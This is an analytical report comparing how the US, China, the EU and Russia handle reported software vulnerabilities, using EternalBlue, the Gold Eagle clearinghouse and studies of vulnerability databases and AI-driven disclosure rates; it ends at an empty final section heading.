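EternalBlue is the standard example of what can go wrong when a government keeps a software flaw secret. It was an NSA exploit for a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could take over a machine remotely without its user clicking on anything, then use it to attack others. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. A former NSA employee told the newspaper that using it was like "fishing with dynamite".

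The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken the agency's tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used the exploit to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the health service's hospital trusts, and auditors estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. In June a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping group Maersk. The White House later put its damage at about $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Flashpoint (2017), a threat intelligence company, described both attacks as background to the charter's release later that year.

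Retention only partly explains this damage. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry appeared, so the worm spread mainly because users were slow to install it. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, which let it spread to fully patched computers. Earlier disclosure would still have helped, because users would have had years instead of weeks to update, and criminals would have had to write their own exploit instead of taking one the NSA had built.

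The danger began before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the patch, together with an exploit for a closely related Windows flaw. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack. Each time an agency uses a secret flaw, it risks revealing the flaw to a capable opponent.

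### Healey and Daniel on a flood of AI-found flaws

In September 2026 Healey returned to the subject with Michael Daniel, who had overseen the equities process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the United States must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because of the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities. They note that the pressure to disclose came partly from the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

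Under the charter's timetable, the volume of flaws alone could overwhelm the process. Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects by July, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules. Suppose a US agency ran a similar model for a year, submitted the same number, and met an objection in one case out of ten. The board would have about 620 disputes to resolve, or about 52 at each monthly meeting. The published figures for 2023 average about three disclosures a month.

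An overloaded board could disclose flaws by default, which would protect users but swamp vendors who already have more reports than they can handle. It could also retain flaws by default by leaving them in the queue. The charter sets deadlines for agencies to respond to a submission, but it requires them to submit flaws only as soon as practicable. An agency could therefore hold thousands of AI-found flaws while its staff checked them, without anyone deciding to keep them.

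AI also affects the board's judgement about each flaw. One of the charter's criteria is how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and a rival with a similar model may well do so. The charter has no provision on AI. It neither permits nor forbids an agency to train a model on retained flaws, but the "national security purposes" that justify retention are broad enough to cover such training.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

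The US government's main response in 2026 to flaws found by AI was a new channel for reporting them. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary, whereas China requires vendors to report flaws.

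Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a web platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They may stay anonymous or leave their details and join the discussion with the vendor, according to the law firm Steptoe. Software then removes duplicates and ranks the reports for CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre, which can take them to vendors. A team of government and industry engineers works on the most urgent fixes. Steptoe writes that VINCE then publishes the flaws and suggested remedies. CERT/CC's long-standing policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, even without a patch, whereas China's rules give researchers no such date.

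Several parts of the government can see the reports before then. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, as managers of the clearinghouse. Validated findings go to vendors, system operators, critical infrastructure companies and federal agencies. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official at the launch as saying that administrators were still building a way to share details of the flaws without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that the White House had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The government has not named the participating companies,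 although Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would take part.

There is little evidence on whether intelligence agencies use the reports. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the executive order required the Treasury to consult the Pentagon, through the director of the NSA, when it formed the clearinghouse. This does not show that the NSA reads the reports, but the Pentagon helps manage Gold Eagle, which gives the NSA a plausible route to them. The equities process offers little protection against such use. If its exemption for flaws from outside researchers covers these reports, the board will never vote to retain a reported flaw, but the exemption does not stop an agency that sees a report from using the flaw until the patch arrives.

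The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle relies on to shield participating companies from lawsuits, sets a stronger limit. The government may use information shared under the act only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems, responding to threats to life and prosecuting certain crimes. The list does not include foreign espionage. It is harder to judge whether the act allows training an AI model, because an agency could describe a model that finds flaws as protection, even though the same model could also find flaws for attackers.

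In February 2026 Congress extended the law only until 30 September, so its future was still uncertain when the clearinghouse opened. The administration wanted ten more years. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Wiley Rein advised companies that contracts or government policies might have to replace the law's protection if it lapsed. The limit on government use of reports submitted after a lapse would then also depend on those contracts or policies.

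Most sceptics doubt that Gold Eagle will be useful, and few accuse it of serving spies. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships instead of building something new. The Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had already launched their own programmes. Katie Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that checks and sorts findings could be valuable, but she doubts that CERT/CC can afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also objects to the Treasury's leading role, since researchers and vendors have built decades of trust with CERT/CC and CISA.

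Others point to the shortage of people who can install patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a practitioner named Krell said that federal agencies were already missing deadlines to fix flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to exploit. Better coordination would give the agencies more flaws to fix without adding engineers.

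Moussouris's most serious warning dates from 2021, when she said of China's rules that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for foreign hackers. Gold Eagle's store should be less complete than China's, because most finders will still go first to the vendor, and the law doesn't require the vendor to pass the report on. But the executive order aims the programme at AI companies, whose models find new flaws in large numbers. If a few of these companies submitted everything they found, Gold Eagle could collect more flaws than China's mandatory system, even though submission is voluntary.

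### The European Union's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union imposes a legal duty to report vulnerabilities, though a much narrower one than China's. Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 September 2026 to manufacturers of almost any product with software in it, including products they sold before that date. They must report a vulnerability only if it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission. They do not have to report a flaw that a researcher or an AI model has found but nobody has yet exploited.

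The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. Within 72 hours it must add general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and any measures users can take. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and covers the severity of the flaw and whatever the manufacturer knows about the attacker. Companies that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

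Manufacturers submit reports through a single platform to the national cyber response team in the country where they have their main establishment and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Researchers have begun to adjust to these rules. Under 1seal's *research disclosure policy*, for example, a vendor's report under Article 14 does not count as a breach of an agreed period of secrecy.

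In October 2023, while the act was still being negotiated, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the 24-hour reporting deadline. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and hackers could steal. They asked that the act require reports only after a fix existed and explicitly ban their use for intelligence, surveillance or offence.

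The final text addresses only some of these concerns. A national team can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives just an outline. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and left out the ban, so Article 14 does not stop a European government from using a reported flaw, though other national or EU law might.

The definition of "actively exploited" limits what such a government could gain. By the time a report arrives, at least one attacker has the flaw and the vendor knows about it, so it is unlikely to stay secret and usable for long. There are also few such flaws. Google's threat analysts counted 75 zero-days under attack worldwide in 2024, while vendors publish thousands of flaws every month. Article 14 also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do, which encourages earlier public warning. For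 these reasons, the rule is a poor way to collect training data.

The act does not affect what European intelligence services do with flaws they find themselves. Britain, now outside the EU, is one of the few European countries to have published rules on this. In November 2018 GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, released an equities process that starts from a preference for disclosure and requires a review of each retained flaw at least once a year. Difficult cases can go to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The process exempts flaws shared by a partner country that has already put them through a similar review. An ally's decision to retain a flaw can therefore bind Britain, much as an agreement with a partner can bind the United States.

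### Russia's database and its proposed reporting law

Russia has a national vulnerability database, but its known rules do not amount to a reporting system like China's. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which is subordinate to the Defence Ministry, has published the database since 2015. The agency also certifies software for government use. In a 2018 study, Recorded Future found that the database listed only about a tenth of known vulnerabilities, often months late. It concluded that the database mainly helped the state control technology companies and users. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyberattacks to a centre run by the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency, but that duty does not extend to newly found flaws.

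Russian lawmakers have tried for several years to give white-hat hackers legal status. One bill would have let hackers test software without the owner's permission if they told the owner about any flaw within five working days. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, rejected it in July 2025 because it did not deal with state secrets and critical infrastructure.

By October 2025 lawmakers were discussing a replacement that would go much further, though there was no official draft yet. Researchers and companies would have to report vulnerabilities to the FSB, its incident centre and FSTEC as well as to the software's owner, and could face criminal charges for passing them on unlawfully.

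In this form, the Russian rule would go further than China's. It would require individual researchers to report flaws, which the Chinese regulations only encourage. It would also send those reports directly to an intelligence service, whereas reports in China reach one only through shared databases. The proposal grew out of an older debate about the legal risks of security testing, so AI is probably not the motive.

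### The rules compared with China's

These rules differ most in who has to report and how early. China collects unpatched flaws from vendors and restricts what finders may publish. The EU collects only flaws that attackers are already exploiting and leaves finders free to publish. The United States also leaves finders free to publish and relies on voluntary reporting, but its deliberate retention of flaws is the most clearly documented. A government can therefore keep flaws for attack without restricting publication, and can collect reports without announcing an intention to attack.

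None of the rules specifically bans training AI on vulnerability reports, so China is not unusual in lacking such a ban. A foreign observer could not take any of these rules as evidence that a government had not begun such training.

| Rules | Duty to report | Recipient | Limit on publication | Bar on offensive or AI-training use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2021 regulations | Vendors, for flaws in their products, within two days | Industry ministry, which shares reports with a police ministry centre and the national response team | Finders may not publish before the vendor acts, except through the authorities | None on either |
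| US: equities process | Government agencies only, for new and non-public flaws | NSA-run secretariat, other agencies and, in disputes, the review board | Agencies keep restricted flaws secret; private finders are free to publish | None; the process allows offensive use and has no rule on AI training |
| US: Gold Eagle | None; participation is voluntary | VINCE and CERT/CC, with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managers | No legal ban; CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days | The 2015 sharing law excludes espionage for reports it covers; no specific rule on AI training |
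| EU: Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers, for actively exploited flaws, within 24 hours | National response team and ENISA | None on finders; manufacturers must inform affected users | None on either |
| Russia: proposal as of October 2025 | Researchers and companies | FSB, its incident centre, FSTEC and the software's owner | Criminal penalties for unlawful transfer | None known |

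## What public vulnerability databases show

Vulnerability databases record which flaws have become public and when. A government that holds flaws back may leave gaps or delays in these records, which outsiders can look for without secret information. Researchers have searched China's databases for such gaps and delays since 2017. Their results mainly help show whether China restricts publication. They can also help show why, because a restriction that Beijing introduced in response to Claude Mythos Preview should appear in the records after April 2026.

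### Late entries in the intelligence ministry's database

The first studies concern the CNNVD, the vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security runs. Recorded Future's *The Dragon Is Winning* (2017) compared it with its American counterpart, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), using 17,940 flaws that both had listed between September 2015 and September 2017. The CNNVD was faster overall, listing a flaw an average of 13 days after its first mention on the web, compared with 33 days for the NVD. CNNVD staff gathered reports from across the web, while NVD staff waited for vendors to submit them.

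A month later, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, examined 268 exceptions, flaws that the NVD had listed within six days but the CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. About 43% of these were rated high severity, compared with roughly a third of all flaws. They estimated a 0.016% probability that such a gap would arise by chance, and concluded that the ministry probably reviewed serious flaws for use in intelligence operations before listing them.

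Their selection rule exaggerates this result. As they note, the NVD lists serious flaws faster than minor ones, so any set of flaws it listed quickly will contain an unusual number of serious ones, regardless of what the Chinese staff did. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by including all the flaws. The CNNVD took about three days longer to list high-severity flaws than the rest, while the NVD listed high-severity flaws sooner. The CNNVD's entries for serious flaws contained no extra detail that would explain the delay, but a difference of three days is weak evidence of espionage.

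Larger delays appear in three batches of flaws that vendors had announced together. After Microsoft's release of 11 April 2017, for example, the CNNVD took 36 days to list two minor flaws and 57 days to list four more serious ones. For a Cisco batch, the corresponding delays were 42 and 148 days. An ordinary backlog should have delayed all the flaws in a batch about equally, so these cases suggest that the CNNVD handled serious flaws separately. But they all come from the 268 exceptions and may not be typical.

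One of the Microsoft flaws published late was in Office, and a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia during the 57-day delay. The longest delay, 236 days, was for a backdoor in a Shanghai company's Android software that sent users' text messages and contact lists to a server in China. Moriuchi and Ladd thought the ministry had probably interfered in both cases, though they could not be certain that it was exploiting the backdoor.

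Moriuchi and Ladd also looked at 32 flaws used by malware linked to Chinese state groups. The NVD had listed 31 of them first. The CNNVD normally came first 43% of the time, so it should have been first on about 13, and they calculated that chance alone would almost never produce such a result. But their own check undermines this finding. They ran the same comparison on 13 flaws linked to the Equation Group, hackers associated with the American NSA, and the NVD had listed 11 of those first. With so few flaws, chance alone would produce a difference between the two groups at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in five.

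A more ordinary explanation fits both groups. Hackers prefer popular products, and the large vendors that make them often coordinate their announcements with the NVD. In coordinated cases, the CNNVD trailed the NVD by a median of one day, as Recorded Future had already found. The CNNVD listed 30 of the 32 flaws within six days.

The strongest evidence came in February 2018, when Recorded Future rechecked the dates and found that the CNNVD had changed 267 of the 268, by 57 days on average, which erased the delays. The CNNVD had also backdated 72 of 75 newer late entries that Recorded Future had not previously identified. A sample of ordinary entries showed no changes. Someone at the database must therefore have searched for late entries and altered them, as Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* argues using before-and-after screenshots.

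The backdating proves concealment and makes the charge of interference more believable, but it does not show what the staff were doing during the delay. Recorded Future saw it as tacit confirmation that the ministry reviews flaws for use in operations, and said there was no other logical explanation. However, an office embarrassed by a public report on its late entries might backdate them whatever had caused the delay.

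Even if Recorded Future is right about the motive, the withholding was mild, because every flaw in the sample had already become public elsewhere. The ministry could leave readers of its database uninformed for some weeks, but a foreign AI developer could find the same flaws on the web, so the delays could not have given China training data that its rivals lacked. The delays do matter for later research, because nobody can rely on the CNNVD's dates without a saved copy of the original entries.

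### The opposite pattern in Russia

Russia's database shows how hard it is to infer offensive use from publication alone. Recorded Future's *Pavlov's Digital House* found that it covered only about a tenth of known flaws in 2018 but listed 30 of the 49 (61%) that Russian state-linked groups had exploited over four years. The Chinese agency, by contrast, seemed slow to list the flaws that its own country's hackers used.

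The most likely reason is again that the software is popular. FSTEC, the Russian agency, says it concentrates on flaws that threaten state systems and critical facilities. Those systems run widely used products, which are also the ones hackers attack. Recorded Future suggested that military intelligence may instead have warned FSTEC about flaws it knew of, or that military hackers may have picked flaws from the list, but it judged the data insufficient to decide. A military intelligence group had used 18 of the 30 flaws on the list. Recorded Future mistakenly took this to mean that FSTEC had published 60% of the flaws the Russian military exploited. Calculating that share would require the total number the military exploited, including those FSTEC left out.

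### Chinese databases after the 2021 regulations

The 2021 regulations had a clearer effect on what China's own databases publish. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industrial control systems section of the CNVD, the national response team's database, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. The CNVD's total output also fell significantly. The intelligence ministry's database, the CNNVD, kept growing, but Cary and Del Rosso could trace each of its entries to another public source, such as a company's website.

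Cary and Del Rosso suspect that entries fell because the industry ministry was not telling the makers of industrial equipment about flaws that others had found. If so, those flaws stayed unpatched while the state knew of them. Cary and Del Rosso also consider whether the CNVD is waiting for patches before it publishes, as the regulations require. That should only delay entries, because the ministry has to pass its reports to the CNVD, which could publish them once the vendor had released a fix. The missing entries did not appear later.

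This is good evidence that the regulations reduced publication inside China, though it covers little more than one full year. It is weaker evidence that the world learned of fewer flaws, because a researcher could still report a flaw directly to a foreign vendor, which would then publish it in the international list. We would need to track flaws in Chinese products across both the Chinese and the international records to tell whether fewer are being published overall or some are just being published elsewhere.

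### What early access to Mythos changed

Mosk did this in November 2026, though his main aim was to measure what early access to Mythos Preview had done for defenders. He used Chinese firms as his main comparison group, so he had to check whether Chinese disclosures had changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

He collected 176,384 CVE records from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in the China National Vulnerability Database. He assigned the flaws to the firms whose products they affect. He counts thirteen firms as having access: the twelve launch members of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, from April 2026, and IBM from May. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic barred from its models throughout the period. Five of them (Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit) account for about two thirds of the group's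 flaws.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without access goes from 10 to 15. The second firm's growth of one half stands in for whatever affected everyone, such as better public tools. Had the first firm grown by the same proportion, it would have reached 45. It reached 90, so the method credits access with a doubling. Mosk's version for many firms and months is:

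log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

Here N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. "Access" equals one for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and zero otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures proportional growth. Adding one to N allows for months without disclosures.

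Mosk estimates β at 0.784 for October 2025 to September 2026. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, this implies that firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase is about threefold in an alternative calculation that gives large firms more weight.

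The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown in proportion without the model. Mosk found no significant divergence between them before the Glasswing firms got access, and no effect when he tested a false launch date of April 2025. But some of the later gap may come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the Glasswing firms could use from February 2026. It was on general sale, but not to Chinese companies. Once Mosk allows for this, the estimate for Mythos falls to about 63%. Chinese firms had domestic models such as DeepSeek V4, whose cyber skills the UK's AI Security Institute placed four to seven months behind those of American models. The comparison is therefore between a very strong model and weaker ones.

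The increase was largest among high-impact flaws, which rose to about two and a half times their expected number. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not clearing a backlog of old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, shifted to searching other vendors' code. Among the 7,237 Mosk followed, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month.

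### Repair times and attacks

Mosk found no sign that a flood of discoveries had slowed repairs among the flaws that became public. He measured vendors' speed using flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, because it records when it reports a flaw and when it announces the flaw after a fix is out. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors were, if anything, faster than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

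These figures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or announced. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of the launch. Vendors may be keeping up with the flaws they publish while a much larger backlog of unpublished flaws builds up.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited the additional flaws. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, and most of the fall came from zero-days, flaws already under attack on the day of publication. The share fell because Glasswing firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of flaws exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 for each month's published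 flaws.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that Mythos deprived attackers of zero-days. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch, and about four a month is too few to reveal a moderate decline. Comparisons with Chinese products are especially uncertain, because only eight flaws in those products had recorded attacks within three months of publication during the study period. The first evidence of such attacks also arrives late, a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing products. Mosk treats the lower share as suggestive.

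### Whether China tightened disclosure after April 2026

If Beijing had reacted to Mythos by withholding reports of flaws in Chinese products, Chinese firms' disclosures would have fallen, and Mosk would have wrongly attributed part of that fall to the model. He knew of no change in the rules, but an unpublished instruction could have had the same effect, so he looked for signs of a tighter policy.

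A flaw in a Chinese product can become public in three ways. The vendor can issue a CVE record, as Huawei does; an independent issuer such as VulDB or MITRE can issue one, usually after a researcher's report; or the flaw can appear only in the Chinese national database. Chinese officials can pressure the vendor and the national database but have little influence over foreign issuers or researchers abroad. Tighter control would therefore shift publication towards the independent issuers and make Chinese products less rewarding for researchers to study.

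The table gives the figures from Mosk, as monthly averages except for the delay.

| Measure for flaws in Chinese products | 2024 | Oct 2025–Mar 2026 | Apr–Sep 2026 | Expected under a tighter policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records from Chinese vendors | 38.7 | 45.7 | 61.5 | Fall |
| CVE records from independent issuers | 108.8 | 99.2 | 123.2 | Little change, or a rise |
| Independent issuers' share | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 | Rise |
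| Share with a CVE identifier | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Fall, if disclosure moved to the Chinese database |
| Share rated high or critical | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Fall, if officials held back serious flaws |
| Independent researchers credited | 28.8 | 49.5 | 57.0 | Fall |
| Median delay from reserving an identifier to publication | 7.9 days | 1.6 days | 8.1 days | Rise |

Chinese vendors published about a third more flaws after the launch. The independent issuers' share barely moved. Mosk averages the monthly shares, which gives 0.63 before the launch and 0.61 after. Dividing the six-month totals instead gives 0.63 and 0.64, so the direction of the change depends on the method. More independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products, including flaws that the vendors published, where official pressure would have its most direct effect.

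Only the delay clearly moved in the direction expected under a tighter policy, with the median rising from 1.6 days to 8.1. But the median was already 7.9 days in 2024, long before Mythos, so the low figure just before the launch is the unusual one. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that officials were taking a week to review each flaw. The delay is also a poor guide to how long a vendor or the state has known of a flaw, because most issuers of records on Chinese products publish almost immediately after reserving an identifier. A change in the mix of issuers could move the median without any change in policy.

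Another of Mosk's results counts against a sudden restriction. He compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms up to the end of May, before any of the 26 could have joined the programme. The Glasswing firms gained about 40% on these firms, compared with about 27% on Chinese firms in the first month of access and 68% in the second. If Chinese publication had been cut sharply that April, the gain on Chinese firms would have been clearly larger than the gain on non-Chinese firms. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small cut.

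The evidence against partial withholding is weaker. The number of CVE records worldwide more than doubled in 2026, and Chinese firms had better AI tools than a year earlier. Chinese vendors might have doubled their output too if nobody had restrained them, so a rise of a third is compatible with publishing some of the new flaws and keeping others. Nobody knows how many flaws the vendors found, so the number missing cannot be calculated.

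The increase in researchers may have another cause. Mosk's count includes researchers inside and outside China, and his results suggest that outsiders who stopped working on the Glasswing firms' code reported more flaws in Chinese products, although few researchers contributed to that estimate. Newcomers working abroad could have hidden a decline among researchers in China, the group the Chinese rules bind. Counting the two groups separately would be a better test.

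A few firms and issuers also strongly influence the totals. Mosk's firm-level figures imply that flaws in Huawei's products fell from about 18 a month in the six months before the launch to 13 in the six months after. Over the same period, flaws in the products of Foxit, a PDF software maker, rose from about 3 a month to 13. If Foxit published most of its own flaws, it could account for more than half of the net increase among Chinese vendors. Huawei's decline is not evidence of a policy, because one company's count can vary for many reasons. VulDB, the largest independent issuer for Chinese products, issued 172 records in April and 18 in July, then recovered. Swings this large could hide the effect of a modest policy change.

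These results make it unlikely that Beijing imposed broad new restrictions on disclosing flaws in Chinese products after seeing Mythos. They are evidence against the version of the training claim in which the government tightened disclosure in 2026 to train its own AI. They do not affect the version in which officials use reports they were already receiving under the 2021 regulations.

### Flaws that Chinese researchers find in foreign products

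Mosk's test covers Chinese products, but an intelligence service would often want flaws in foreign ones, such as Windows, iPhones and Android. The Chinese regulations let researchers report these flaws to the foreign vendor. If researchers reported them to the state instead, Microsoft, Apple and Google would credit fewer Chinese researchers. Such a decline might have begun in 2018, when Chinese teams stopped competing abroad, or in late 2021, when the regulations took effect.

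Bug-hunting contests continued in China after the regulations took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent* had predicted that the regulations would shut off an important source of vulnerability information and almost certainly end such contests and private bounties in China. The Tianfu Cup took place in October 2021, a month after the rules took effect, and again in 2023. Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) reports that more of the targets at the 2023 event were Chinese products, although the top prizes still went to exploits against Western ones.

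Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction directly in *Dragon tails*. They tracked the credits that a selection of software companies and open-source projects gave to researchers, and looked for a shift when the Chinese rules changed. They concluded that national regulations did affect the supply of research in some circumstances, but less strongly or consistently than one might expect. Their study appeared only a year after the rules took effect, so it could not show a slow decline.

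Before the 2021 regulations, the United States had put several Chinese technology firms on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Cary and Del Rosso, summarising work by Scott and colleagues, write that reports from the listed firms then fell significantly. A drop in Chinese credits around that time could therefore result from American sanctions rather than Chinese secrecy.

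The Chinese researchers who contributed most to the Apple, Android and Microsoft bounty programmes worked for companies that also supplied the most flaws to the Ministry of State Security, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. Supplying the ministry evidently did not stop a company's staff from reporting flaws to American vendors.

Yearly counts of Chinese reports would need careful interpretation because, according to Lawfare, a handful of individuals made an outsized contribution to the Chinese total. Benincasa reports that many members of Vulcan, a leading team at the security company Qihoo 360, left in 2021 to found a company called Cyber Kunlun. The regulations took effect the same year, so either the departures or the new rules could explain any later fall in Qihoo 360's credits.

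Mosk's database may already contain the data for a better test. It runs to October 2026 and lists 41,299 credited researchers, many with an employer's name. Mosk groups them by whose code they study, but someone could instead count the credits that Microsoft, Apple and Google gave to staff of Chinese companies before and after April 2026. The count would be incomplete, since more than a quarter of the records name no finder and a cautious researcher can report anonymously, but it would still show a large fall.

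Even a complete count would show only which flaws were reported to vendors, not which were also reported to the Chinese government. At the Tianfu Cup in October 2021, Chinese researchers demonstrated flaws in software from VMware, an American company. When VMware released patches in February 2022, it said the researchers had reported the flaws to the Chinese government "in accordance with their laws", but it later retracted the statement, as Benincasa recounts. If the original statement was right, the government could have known of the flaws for up to four months before the patches, even though the public record looks like ordinary coordinated disclosure.

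Flaws that never reach a vendor or a public database are even harder to study because they leave no record. Mosk accepts that his data cannot exclude such withholding. The data also would not show whether a government had kept copies of flaws that did become public. A government could train a model on every report it received and still let each disclosure go ahead on schedule, without changing any of the published counts.

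## What records of attacks show

Investigators who examine a hacked network can often tell which vulnerability let the intruder in, and sometimes who the intruder was. If a government passes the vulnerability reports it collects to its hackers, some of the reported flaws should turn up in attacks before the vendor has a patch. The American use of EternalBlue shows that states attack with flaws they keep secret, but the United States did not get that flaw through a reporting law. Almost all the evidence about reported flaws concerns China.

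### Microsoft's inference and Perlroth's claim

Microsoft (2022) wrote in its annual threat review that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the past year. It said the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of China's disclosure rules, which might let parts of the government stockpile reported flaws and turn them into weapons.

Microsoft did not say how many zero-days it had attributed to Chinese groups in either year. Its chart counts publicly disclosed zero-days from all attackers. That count doubled before the rules existed, from 22 in the year to June 2020 to 44 in the year to June 2021, then fell to 41 in the following year, which included the rules' first ten months. Chinese use could have risen even though the total fell slightly, but outsiders cannot check this without Microsoft's count for Chinese groups.

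Microsoft also listed five flaws that it said Chinese state groups were the first to exploit. One, in SolarWinds' file transfer software, was already under attack by July 2021, two months before the rules took effect. SolarWinds credited Microsoft with telling it about the flaw, so it probably had nothing to report earlier. Three others were in Zoho's password and help-desk products and in Atlassian's Confluence, and Microsoft gave no sign that anyone had reported them to a Chinese ministry before the attacks. The fifth, in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, is a stronger case because a Chinese hacking contest had just revealed it.

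The review also wrongly states that the rules require flaws to be reported to the government before the vendor hears of them. The vendors themselves make the report, within two days, so this duty can supply only flaws that vendors are already working to patch. The NSA used EternalBlue for years, but an attacker could not expect to use these flaws for that long.

Days after Microsoft's review came out, Cimpanu (2022) replied in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year* that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory. He pointed out that the products on Microsoft's list had a series of serious flaws, so Chinese groups might simply have been searching the same products as everyone else. China also has a large security industry, and an agency can buy a flaw from a contractor who will keep quiet about it.

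Nicole Perlroth, who investigated the trade in exploits as a reporter for The New York Times, agrees with Microsoft. She told the writer Chang Che that zero-day exploits linked to Chinese hackers rose sharply after the law, and that China had used its authoritarian system to its advantage. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Che's essay, reports her remarks without a count to support them, so they add no data to Microsoft's.

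### Zero-days attributed to each state

Google's threat analysts publish the most useful yearly counts of zero-days. They define a zero-day as a flaw exploited before a patch was publicly available, even if the vendor already knew of it. A flaw that leaked from a vendor's report to a ministry would therefore count if someone exploited it before a patch was available. The table gives the figures from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

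| Year | All zero-days | Chinese state-linked groups | North Korean state groups | Criminals seeking money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 | Not given | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | At least 10 | 0 | 9 |

These Chinese figures start more than a year after the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether use jumped in 2021. Use did not climb steadily afterwards, but the figures are too small to be strong evidence of any trend. If Chinese groups had used zero-days at a constant average rate of nine a year, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in four. The actual variation from chance should be wider still, because attackers often combine several flaws in one operation.

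Charrier and colleagues give no count for the years before the rules, but they write that Chinese groups have used more zero-days than any other state's groups for nearly a decade, so China's lead began several years before its reporting law. The worldwide total has stayed between 60 and 100 a year since 2021, above its earlier level, which suggests a change that affected attackers in many countries.

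### Other explanations for a rise

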